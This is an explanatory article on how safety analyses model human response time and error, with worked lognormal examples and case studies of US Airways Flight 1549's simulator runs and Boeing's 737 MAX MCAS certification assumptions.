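# Human response delay and uncertainty in safety analyses of human-in-the-loop systems

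## What a safety analysis assumes about the person in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine does most of the work, but a person has to act at certain points to keep it safe. Examples include airliners, nuclear power stations, partly automated cars, and many AI agents (AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out a task over many steps) when a person approves or watches what they do. Before such a system goes into service, engineers usually write a safety analysis, which lists the faults that could occur and what would stop each one from becoming an accident. For some faults, the only safeguard is a person, who must notice the problem and do the right thing in time.

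The analysis then needs a number for how quickly that person responds. The simplest choice is a single response time for every person and occasion, usually with the correct action certain to follow. This fixed-response assumption keeps the calculation easy but leaves out decision friction, which is everything that separates a real response from an instant and correct one, such as surprise, diagnosis, hesitation, consultation, competing tasks and error. Engineers try to account for that friction with human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating human error probabilities. A human error probability is the chance that a required human action is wrong, missing or late.

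### The four stages of a response

Suppose a storage tank is filling too fast and an alarm sounds in the control room. If the operator closes the inlet valve soon enough, nothing spills. The response time runs from the first available sign of the problem (here the alarm) to the completed corrective action (the closed valve). In that time, the operator has to notice the alarm (detection), work out what it means (diagnosis), choose what to do (decision) and do it (execution).

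The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses nearly the same division in IDHEAS-ECA, a human reliability method whose manual it published in 2022. The manual calls diagnosis "understanding" and adds coordination between teams, for when the control room crew has to work with people elsewhere in the plant. Analysts must count response time until the plant reaches the required condition, because an operator can start cooling a reactor with a few hand movements, but the cooling itself takes far longer.

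Each stage of a response can take longer than expected, for different reasons. Operators can fail to detect a problem even when little else is going on. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes a simulator exercise in which fourteen crews had to notice that a cooling pump had stopped. One crew missed the alarm, even though the alarm panel had been dark until then and nothing foreseeable made the alarm hard to see. Competing alarms and interruptions make detection harder, and after a fire or an earthquake operators may also have to look after injured colleagues.

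Diagnosis takes longer when instruments disagree, or when the crew must watch a reading develop before its cause becomes clear. Decisions take longer when several people share authority, because they have to consult, agree and sometimes wait for more information. Execution may require staff to travel, use tools and get through locked doors. In one example in the NRC manual, a crew needs 30 minutes to bring a portable generator into use, though highly experienced staff might need 25 and less experienced staff 40.

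### Startle, surprise and time pressure

An emergency also affects the person directly. In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) separate two reactions that people in aviation often confuse. Startle is an involuntary bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. The muscles tense and the heart speeds up. Surprise is a mental reaction to a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive. Either can occur alone. Someone who knows that a loud noise is coming may still flinch, and an automatic system that quietly stops working can surprise a crew without startling anyone.

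Startle and surprise delay a person in different ways. After a startle, according to the review, simple movements are impaired for about 3 seconds, complex ones for up to 10, and information processing for 30 to 60. The review gives no comparable figure for surprise. A surprised person has to form a new picture of the situation, which takes longer the further the old picture was from the truth. Surprise also appears to be more common. A search of a US database of aviation incident reports for 1994 to 2013 found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle, although these counts are rough because people use the words interchangeably.

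*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects. In the experiment, 26 professional pilots each flew eight simulated flights while listening to a series of digits and clicking a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Their answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each additional point on a five-point startle scale, or about a fifth of a second from the bottom of the scale to the top. An engine failure, which the pilots had to correct by hand, slowed their answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, in addition to any effect of startle. Ratings of surprise had no significant effect of their own.

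This does not show that startle and surprise are harmless, because Chen and colleagues timed a side task rather than the response to the emergency, the pilots knew they were in no danger, and the surprising events may have been too easy to make sense of. Delays measured in the laboratory are similarly short. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a visual surprise lengthened reactions by up to 700 milliseconds. A delay of many seconds probably has more to do with working out what has happened, often while keeping the machine under control. An analyst who adds only half a second to a reaction time for surprise therefore leaves out most of such a delay.

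Time pressure often makes people faster, but they tend to make more mistakes. In *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios*, an experiment on choices between losses at different dates, a time limit cut the average decision time from 2.9 seconds to 1.5. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* gave people pattern puzzles under different time limits. Under the mild limit, almost everyone had enough time to finish at a normal pace, but people hurried anyway. On average they finished with half the time unused, and they got more answers wrong than people without a limit. Accordingly, the NRC method raises the estimated chance of a cognitive error under time pressure and leaves the estimated time unchanged.

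### Late, wrong and missing responses

A response can fail in three ways. The operator of the tank may close the right valve after the tank has overflowed, close the wrong valve, or do nothing. All three occur in real emergencies. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) describes airline pilots who, when surprised by a critical situation, reacted ineffectively or inappropriately, or failed to react in time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* describes reactions ranging from freezing to overreacting at the controls. In an example from the review by Diarra and colleagues, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled on its approach, and the pilot responded quickly but instinctively pulled back on the controls, which is the opposite of what a stall requires.

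Engineers call a missing action an error of omission and a wrong one an error of commission. One slip can be both. An operator who switches off the wrong pump has left running the pump that should be off, and has also stopped one that the plant may need.

An analysis should distinguish between slow responses, missed alarms and wrong actions because they call for different remedies. More time helps a person who is slow. It doesn't help a person who never noticed the alarm unless another alarm follows, and it helps a person who has acted wrongly only if the mistake becomes visible while it is still reversible. A model must therefore include the probability that the person makes the required response at all, as well as the response time. If one operator in twenty never reacts to the alarm, at least 5% of responses fail, however much time a larger tank provides.

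Lateness and cognitive error can be hard to separate in recorded data. A crew may open the wrong procedure, realise the mistake and finish correctly but late. The NRC method counts lateness and cognitive error separately, so it defines the time required as the time a crew needs when it makes no cognitive error. But Chang points out that the recorded times analysts rely on include crews that made such errors and recovered. An analyst who uses those times and then adds a separate probability of error may count some failures twice.

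### Approval and intervention

How much a delay matters depends on what the system does before the person responds. Some systems stop and wait for an answer. For example, an AI agent may request permission before it deletes a file, and if nobody answers, the file stays where it is. Other systems carry on until somebody stops them. If the agent deletes files on its own while a person watches the log, the longer that person takes to react, the more files it can delete.

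An approval system waits for a person's permission to act, while an intervention system acts unless a person stops it. Delay in an approval system can be expensive and frustrating, but it is safe if the system can safely wait, so the main danger is a mistaken approval. In an intervention system, a late response can be as bad as none. Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed on landing at San Francisco in 2013, shows how little time a person may have to respond. A NASA document quotes the accident investigators' conclusion that a low-speed warning would still have come only about 11 seconds before impact, and that the crew would have needed more time than that to correct the problem.

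A small design choice can turn a system that waits for approval into one that acts unless someone stops it. If a request for approval expires after five minutes and the machine then goes ahead, the person has five minutes to intervene, however the request is labeled. An analyst should therefore check what the system does when nobody answers.

### Time required against time available

The basic model for an intervention system compares the time required with the time available. The time required is how long a person or crew needs to complete the response. The time available is the period after the first sign during which a correct response can still prevent the harm. If the time required is longer, the response comes too late.

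In the tank example, with invented numbers, the tank overflows 120 seconds after the alarm. The median time required is 60 seconds, so half of all responses take longer than that. Under the fixed-response assumption, every response takes exactly 60 seconds, the operator always has a minute to spare, and the analysis shows no failures.

Now let the time vary. Suppose that it follows a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.6. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In practice this means that responses spread out by multiplication and not by addition: one that takes twice the median is as likely as one that takes half of it. With a log standard deviation of 0.6, about two thirds of responses fall between 33 and 109 seconds. The chance of a late one is

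P(time required > 120 s) = 1 − Φ((ln 120 − ln 60) / 0.6) = 1 − Φ(ln 2 / 0.6) = 1 − Φ(1.155) ≈ 0.12

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. About 88% of the curve lies below 1.155, so about 12% of responses come too late, even though the typical operator needs only half of the time available.

The late responses come from the long right tail that distributions of human response times usually have. The tail is on the right because response times cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Delays also compound, since an operator who misreads the alarm may check the wrong instrument and then have to start again. The NRC manual describes the same pattern in control rooms, where most crews finish near the median and a few need much longer, for reasons that go beyond differences in training. The manual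 recommends the lognormal distribution for the time required because it fitted recorded crew times better than the alternatives analysts tried. Chang, using additional data, reports that it generally fits best.

The shape of the distribution is therefore reasonably well supported, at least for control rooms, but its width is much less certain and strongly affects the answer. In the table, the median stays at 60 seconds and only the log standard deviation changes. For the two rows from Chang, that value is calculated from his ratio of the 95th percentile (the time within which 95% of responses finish) to the median.

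| Log standard deviation | Where the value comes from | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | NRC manual, control room actions | 95 s | 0.7% |
| 0.42 | Chang, a bound for long actions (ratio of 2) | 120 s | 5% |
| 0.6 | The tank example | 161 s | 12% |
| 1.09 | Chang, upper end of the data (ratio of 6) | 360 s | 26% |

The fixed-response assumption gives zero in every row. Chang also reports that the spread is widest for actions under about 20 minutes, so a one-minute response may well belong in the lower half of the table, although some of that spread comes from crews that made errors and recovered. The time available is also uncertain. In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) treat both the time available and the time required as quantities that need probability distributions.

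### Four forms of model

A safety analysis can represent the person's response time in four ways, each of which asks for more data than the one before.

A fixed time is a single number, such as 60 seconds. It is easy to check and to write into a regulation, and it is adequate when the time available is long enough for even the slowest people to finish.

An analysis can allow for delay by adding a margin to a fixed response time, but the result depends on how the analyst chooses the margin. An analyst who doubled the operator's 60 seconds as a precaution would get exactly 120 seconds and judge the design just acceptable, yet one response in eight would still take longer than that. Covering 95% of responses would require an allowance of 161 seconds, and the tank would then fail the test.

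A distribution describes how likely each response time is, so the analysis produces a probability of failure rather than the pass or fail that a fixed response time gives. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that single values have served the nuclear industry well, but warn that these values can hide the risk caused by differences between crews and conditions.

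A safety analysis can use a distribution of response times that depends on the situation, such as how familiar the fault is or how many other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Jefferson and colleagues fit a basic distribution to simulator times, then adjust it for such factors. If an unfamiliar fault doubled the tank operator's median time to 120 seconds, half of the responses to that fault would come too late.

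## US Airways Flight 1549: adding 35 seconds to a simulation

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In its investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined whether the crew could have glided back to a runway.

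The answer depends on how soon the crew would have turned back. After an accident, investigators have to assume a response time, much as manufacturers do when they seek certification for a new aircraft. The NTSB tried response times of zero and 35 seconds and got different outcomes.

### The simulator runs

The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes three days of tests at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. Investigators matched the simulators to the accident flight's weather, weight and flight path as closely as possible. Pilots flew 20 return attempts in an engineering simulator, each starting shortly before the engines lost thrust. The NTSB discarded five of them because of poor data or simulator malfunctions. For the other 15, the table shows how often an immediate turn towards an airport ended in a successful landing. Teterboro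 is a smaller airport across the Hudson in New Jersey.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 (53%) |

The pilots made one attempt with a 35-second delay, to LaGuardia runway 13, and it failed. It is unclear from the report whether the 15 attempts include this run. If they do, immediate turns succeeded in 8 of 14 attempts rather than 8 of 15, a small difference.

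There was only one delayed attempt, though popular accounts often describe several that all failed. Other accounts leave out the failures among the immediate turns. CBS News' *"Miracle on the Hudson" Gets a Second Look* (2010), published the day the NTSB adopted its report, described pilots repeatedly getting back to LaGuardia and didn't mention the failed attempts. It did quote the investigators' caveat that a real crew would have needed time to recognise the problem and choose a course of action.

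Every simulator pilot had a full briefing before the run, so they knew the engines were about to fail and had almost nothing to detect, diagnose or decide. The immediate turns therefore tested little more than execution, and almost half of them still failed. No crew flew the scenario without a briefing, so the tests can't show how much the briefing helped.

The 35 seconds represent the missing stages. In a footnote, the NTSB describes them as an allowance for recognising the extent of the thrust loss and deciding what to do, but the footnote does not derive the number. The delayed run therefore still relies on a fixed, though longer, response time.

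### What the crew did in the time

The table lists what happened in the first seconds of the real emergency, according to the cockpit recordings. Times start when the captain said "birds", about one second before the bird strike.

| Seconds after "birds" | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The engine noise begins to fall |
| 5 | The captain says that both engines are losing speed |
| 8–11 | He switches on the engine ignition and starts the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity |
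| 13 | He takes over the controls from the first officer |
| 18 | He asks for the checklist for loss of thrust in both engines |
| 20 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 3,060 feet |
| 23 | He begins an emergency call and says that they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 32 | The controller tells him to turn left to a heading of 220 degrees |
| 36 | The captain repeats the heading |
| 40 | The first officer starts the checklist |
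| 55 | The controller offers runway 13 |
| 60 | The captain declines and says that they may end up in the Hudson |
| 75 | He notices the left engine recovering slightly |
| 100 | He asks about Teterboro |
| 135 | He rules out Teterboro |
| 213 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

Whether 35 seconds is a fair allowance depends on which event counts as the decision. The captain announced a return to LaGuardia after 23 seconds, so 35 seconds is too long if the announcement counts. But it is too short if a later event counts, because he didn't reject LaGuardia until 60 seconds had passed, and he considered Teterboro for more than half a minute after that.

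The crew was busy for most of this time. The captain had to keep the aircraft flying as its speed fell, and another pilot's transmission blocked the opening "mayday" of his emergency call. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, which were too damaged for a restart to help.

### How long a runway stayed within reach

Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, calculated how late the crew could have turned back and still reached LaGuardia. They took the aircraft's recorded position, height and heading every four seconds after the "birds" callout and searched for a gliding path from each point to a runway there.

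The main input is the glide ratio, which is the distance an aircraft covers for each unit of height it loses. For an A320 without thrust, Paul and colleagues used 17.25:1 in straight flight. Turning costs extra height, and at a bank angle of φ the ratio falls to

g(φ) = 17.25 × cos φ

At 45 degrees of bank, this gives a glide ratio of about 12.2:1. A steep turn can still be worth the lower ratio because it is much tighter. At the best gliding speed, the radius is about 4,500 feet with 45 degrees of bank, compared with 12,300 feet with 20. The team repeated the calculation with a ratio of 19:1 to account for the left engine's remaining power.

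| Start of the return, seconds after "birds" | Runways within reach, no thrust (17.25:1) | Runways within reach, some thrust (19:1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–12 | 13, 22 | 13, 22, 31 |
| 16–24 | 13, 22 | 13, 22 |
| 28 | 13 | 13, 22 |
| 32 | none | 13, 22 |
| 36 | none | 13 |
| 40 | none | none |

Delay made little difference at first, because the aircraft was still climbing on the speed it had before the strike. But between 28 and 40 seconds, it lost about 600 feet, or 50 feet a second. At a glide ratio of 17.25:1, the height lost each second would have allowed about 860 feet of straight glide, although part of that height became extra speed.

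*Emergency Landing Automation Aids* (Atkins, 2010) had already made a similar calculation, which included the wind and assumed 35-degree turns and a steeper glide of about 15:1. Atkins writes that LaGuardia remained within reach for about 16 seconds after the bird strike, but she counts from the top of the climb, about 16 seconds after "birds". Her last workable starting point is the same recorded position that Paul and colleagues label 28 seconds, and she found no path from the next one. The results match only partly, because from that position Atkins found a path only to runway 22, and Paul and colleagues, assuming no thrust, only to runway 13.

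Both calculations assume a flawless glide from the first second. Paul and colleagues left wind, pilot error and uncertainty about thrust to future work, and the latest returns they found all need 45 degrees of bank. Their program also found no path to Teterboro, although the team had landed there in simulator trials, so a failed search doesn't prove that a runway was out of reach.

Two starting positions in the paper also look wrong. The latitude for 36 seconds is about eight miles south of where the aircraft must have been, and the text on the 32-second failure without thrust gives the position for 40 seconds. If these are misprints, they don't affect the limits of 28 and 36 seconds. If the team used these positions in the calculations, both limits are uncertain, but a runway was still within reach at 28 seconds without thrust and at 32 seconds with some thrust.

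During each delay, these calculations follow the path of the real flight, in which the captain was already turning left. By 36 seconds, the nose had swung about 40 degrees from north. A crew that flew straight ahead while it worked out the problem would have started its return from a different place.

### What one delayed run can support

The pilots tried no delay between zero and 35 seconds, so the simulations can't show whether a return stops being possible after 5 seconds or after 30. They therefore do not establish the conclusion the NTSB drew from them, that the aircraft could have reached an airport only by turning towards it immediately. The trajectory calculations suggest that a well-flown return could have started considerably later.

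The single run provides almost no information about the chance of success after a 35-second delay. If the delay made no difference and pilots still reached runway 13 in five out of seven attempts, a single attempt would fail 29% of the time. One failure in one run is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 95%. Even ten failures in ten runs would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

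The calculations by Paul and colleagues are better evidence than the failed run that 35 seconds was too long. A turn begun 35 seconds after the strike starts about 36 seconds after "birds", which is beyond their limit without thrust and right at their limit with some thrust. The failed run is consistent with their results, but it would also be consistent with many others.

### What the crew could not know

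The people who made these calculations knew the aircraft's exact position and that thrust would never return, whereas the crew did not even have a computed glide path. A restart could not fix the engines because combustion had continued in both, but the NTSB found that the pilots could not have learned this from anything in the cockpit. The left engine's slight recovery after 75 seconds gave them some reason to keep trying to restart the engines.

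*Airbus SAS A320-214 US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that airlines trained pilots for the loss of both engines only at high altitude. Airbus had designed the dual-engine failure checklist for use above 20,000 feet. It was three pages long, and the crew ran out of time before finishing the first of its three parts.

Sullenberger also had to consider what would happen if he was wrong about reaching a runway. In testimony that Atkins quotes, he said of LaGuardia, "I had to make sure I could make it before I chose that option." Once he had committed to the airport, he could no longer have landed on the river. A runway may have been within reach, but if he could not be confident of that, trying for it could have been a bad gamble even if it succeeded.

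The good outcome of the ditching does not by itself prove that the river was the safer choice. The NTSB attributed the survival of everyone on board partly to the crew's skill, but also to rescuers who happened to be nearby and an aircraft that happened to carry equipment for long flights over water.

Paul and colleagues conclude that the pilots could have avoided a water landing if they had been able to see the calculated paths at the time. This conclusion is an argument for new equipment. Atkins makes the same argument, and her program produces a landing plan in less than a second. She writes that no commercial airliner carried such a system at the time, so the result is little help in judging what this crew should have done.

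### A better counterfactual

To estimate what a typical crew would have achieved, investigators would need pilots who did not expect the failure. They could introduce it during a routine simulator session, with the same ambiguous engine readings, and record which landing site each crew chose and when. Some crews would turn back at once, some would spend longer working on the engines, and some would choose the river.

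Separate runs, with several attempts at each of a range of delays, would show how the chance of reaching a runway falls as the return starts later. For crews that try to return, the two sets of results combine as

P(runway) = Σ P(delay = d) × P(runway | delay = d)

where the sum runs over all delays d. The first term comes from the unbriefed crews and the second from the runs with set delays.

Variation in the delay can change the answer considerably. In an invented example, crews must start back within 28 seconds to reach the runway. If every crew takes exactly 35 seconds, none reaches it. If the delay instead varies around a median of 35 seconds, with the same lognormal spread as in the tank example (a log standard deviation of 0.6), about 35% of crews start in time. If five in seven of those complete the landing, as the briefed pilots did on runway 13, about 25% of all crews reach the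 runway. The true figure would be above zero but probably below 25%, because a late start leaves less room for error.

A full comparison must also include the consequences of failure. The NTSB notes that a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan and endangering people on the ground. Even without counting those people, the briefed pilots' results are a reason not to try. The pilots failed in two of seven attempts. If each failure killed all 155 people on board, that rate would mean an average of 44 deaths per attempt, and the failure rate across all 15 runs would mean 72. Some failed landings might be survivable, which would lower both figures, and deaths on the ground would raise them.

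Ditching would be the better choice if its expected number of deaths was lower. This comparison doesn't depend on the 35-second run, but it requires an estimate of how dangerous a ditching looked beforehand. The NTSB's tests suggest that the danger was considerable. In 12 usable simulations of a landing on the Hudson, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique, touched down at an angle as shallow as the aircraft's certification assumed.

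## Boeing 737 MAX: a certification that assumed a prompt and correct response

Like the investigators of Flight 1549, Boeing had to assume how quickly pilots would respond when it sought certification for the 737 MAX. It assumed that they would quickly recognise and correct a fault in an automatic function that could push the nose down. That fault occurred on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within 13 minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on the two flights.

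### How MCAS worked

Boeing added the function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's new, larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and a wing stalls when this angle becomes too large. MCAS pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots make the same kind of adjustment, called trim, with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

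According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches, but if the measured angle of attack was still too high, it started again five seconds later. They could disable it with two cutout switches, which disconnected the trim motor, but then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

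MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down when there was no need.

### The four assumptions and the hazard class

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions when it assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation:

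1. Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce or remove any heavy force on the controls, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

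Boeing's assumptions for flight controls were the same on all its models and were consistent with federal regulations and FAA guidance. The regulations require that pilots can initially counter such failures without exceptional skill or strength. The assumption of immediate action comes almost word for word from AC 25-7C, the FAA's flight test guide at the time. Under the guide, manufacturers were to treat the forces a pilot feels while regaining control after a failure as brief, because the pilot would trim them away at once.

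Engineers can measure how much strength an action takes, because that is a property of the aircraft. They need a different kind of evidence to predict whether pilots will recognise a fault, trim immediately and remember the right procedure.

From these assumptions, Boeing concluded that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier, and could then return to level flight with the column or the trim switches. It also concluded that if the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with its own procedure. Boeing therefore classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". This class ranks above "minor" and below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and covers failures that reduce control or redundancy, or add to the crew's workload.

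The fault's class determines how reliable the equipment has to be. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that Boeing's rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor. The reasoning was partly circular. Boeing rated the fault as moderate because it assumed pilots would correct it, and that rating then allowed a design in which one bad sensor could cause the fault and pilots were the main protection.

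In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities criticised this order of work. They found that Boeing relied on the crew first for MCAS, although its own instructions for safe design called for engineers to try to remove a hazard, or add protective features and warnings, before relying on the crew.

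### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing checked its hazard ratings with pilots in an engineering simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the column getting heavier.

The tests did not include the faulty sensor. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to an MCAS activation, whatever its cause. But a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. All of these occurred on both accident flights, and the stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off, before MCAS activated.

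The simulator pilots therefore had a single problem with one set of symptoms, whereas airline crews faced several problems at once and had to decide which procedure to follow first. The tests can support the claim that a pilot who sees only a moving stabiliser will correct it, but they provide little evidence about a pilot who has already spent a minute or more dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments.

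Boeing's assumption about the crew's response also led it to leave repeated MCAS activations out of its analysis. In June 2016, a Boeing test pilot noticed that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim. According to the House committee, an engineer replied that he didn't consider this a safety matter, except that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, they reasoned that the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each activation. If a crew restores only part of the trim each time, the aircraft gets further out of trim with each activation.

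### What the crews did

The NTSB compared the assumptions with three flights on which a faulty sensor activated MCAS. One was the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its accident, which a different crew landed safely. The NTSB took its account from preliminary accident reports and stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

| Flight | First MCAS activation | How the crew responded | Use of the cutout switches |
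|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | 10 seconds | Countered it with the trim switches | After several activations; the captain turned the motor back on, the problem returned, and he cut it out again |
| Lion Air 610 | 10 seconds | Countered more than 20 activations over about 6 minutes, but not the last few fully | None reported |
| Ethiopian 302 | 9 seconds | Partly countered the first activation, about 3 seconds after it ended, and fully countered the second | After the second activation, with the aircraft still out of trim; the motor was apparently on again shortly before impact |

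The Ethiopian captain began to trim about 12 seconds after the stabiliser started to move, 3 seconds after its 9-second movement ended. That is slow compared with "immediate", but delay was only part of the problem. All three crews used the trim switches in the right direction, but none carried out the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first activation.

MCAS's behaviour may have made the diagnosis harder. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement, but the movement stopped when they trimmed and began again five seconds later. On the previous Lion Air flight, the crew noticed the pattern only after several repetitions. The captain's decision to turn the motor back on looks like a mistake, but it also showed him the cause, because the problem returned almost at once.

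The Ethiopian flight shows that a correct action can come too late to be enough. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which stopped MCAS but left the nose-down trim in place, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They could then trim only with the hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster and further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the trim motor was connected again. MCAS activated five seconds later.

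The Joint Authorities Technical Review team tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that it did not reproduce the forces on the hand wheel, so it could not have revealed this difficulty. The team recommended that the FAA make sure the runaway procedure sufficiently emphasizes using the electric trim to restore balance before cutting out the motor.

### Where the four seconds came from

In its guidance for flight tests, the FAA often assumes that a pilot takes 1 second to recognise a malfunction and another 3 seconds to react. It tells test pilots to wait that long because they know which fault is coming, as the briefed pilots did in the Flight 1549 simulations. If they corrected it instantly, the aircraft would seem safer than it is.

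The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers appeared to treat the total of 4 seconds, a minimum delay for test pilots, as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within that time.

For MCAS, the estimate led to a reassuring result. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so in 4 seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble. The first activations on the three flights lasted 9 or 10 seconds, long enough for about two and a half degrees.

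The 4 seconds also cover only the time until the pilot begins to recover, and leave out the time needed to finish trimming, find the right procedure and operate the cutout switches.

The reviewers found no studies that supported the guidance, and could not establish what it was based on. They traced the 3-second reaction time to the era of a 1968 FAA circular, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Today's automation is more reliable, so pilots have less reason to watch it closely, and the automation can mask a failure until late. According to the guidance, some faults take longer to notice than others, but manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second. A company that used the standard value therefore needed no evidence for it.

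The available research suggested longer response times. In several FAA studies cited by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), a NASA study of active airline pilots, is more relevant because non-airline pilots may have less training. According to the reviewers, the airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. Surprise therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

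### The slow pilot in Boeing's simulator

According to the House committee, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues in November 2012 about simulator tests in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, which the pilot makes progressively tighter. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic".

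The engineer asked whether Boeing should keep the rating at "hazardous" or raise it to "catastrophic" on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing kept it at "hazardous". Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated in six internal documents on MCAS that a typical reaction took about 4 seconds and that a reaction of more than 10 seconds was catastrophic, because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing these documents with the FAA. The MAX programme's former chief engineer and its former general manager both said they had not known of the result.

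In the documents that the House committee quotes, the 10-second figure is the outcome of one simulated manoeuvre, a wind-up turn. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* instead describes 10 seconds as a general threshold above which certain failures count as catastrophic. Wind-up turns are demanding and rare in airline flying, and Boeing's "major" rating applied to normal flight. The test did not show that every pilot on an ordinary flight had 10 seconds to act. On the accident flights, the crews kept control for several minutes after the first activation.

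Still, the test showed that a trained test pilot could take more than twice the typical time to respond, and that the fault's severity depended on the response time. Boeing based the hazard class on the typical time and recorded the slow response as a separate scenario. It could instead have asked how often slow responses would occur.

### How rare a slow response would have to be

Safety engineers assign each hazard class a limit on how often a failure may happen. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a limit of one in 1,000 for a "minor" failure and one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one. The customary limits are one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one.

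Suppose that a fault is "major" if the crew responds promptly and catastrophic if it doesn't. The rate of catastrophes is then

rate of catastrophes = rate of faults × P(slow response)

If the fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the highest acceptable chance of a slow response is

P(slow response) = (1 / 1,000,000,000) / (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 10,000

An analyst who accepts the "major" class for such a fault therefore assumes that, in total, at most one crew in 10,000 will respond slowly, take the wrong action or never recognise the fault.

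The table shows how hard this limit is to meet, even with Boeing's typical response time of 4 seconds as the median. It assumes that response times are lognormal and that responses longer than 10 seconds are catastrophic. The spreads are the same as those used earlier for the storage tank.

| Log standard deviation | Chance of a response over 10 s | Compared with the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
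| 0.28 | 0.05% (about 1 in 1,900) | 5 times too high |
| 0.42 | 1.5% (about 1 in 70) | 150 times too high |
| 0.6 | 6% (about 1 in 16) | 600 times too high |
| 1.09 | 20% (1 in 5) | 2,000 times too high |

Most of these spreads come from nuclear control rooms, and the 10-second figure comes from a wind-up turn, so the table is an illustration and not an estimate for the MAX. But the limit would be hard for any group of people to meet. Meeting it would require a log standard deviation below 0.25, with 95% of crews responding within about 6 seconds. Even then, the result would depend on the far end of the distribution, where nobody has data.

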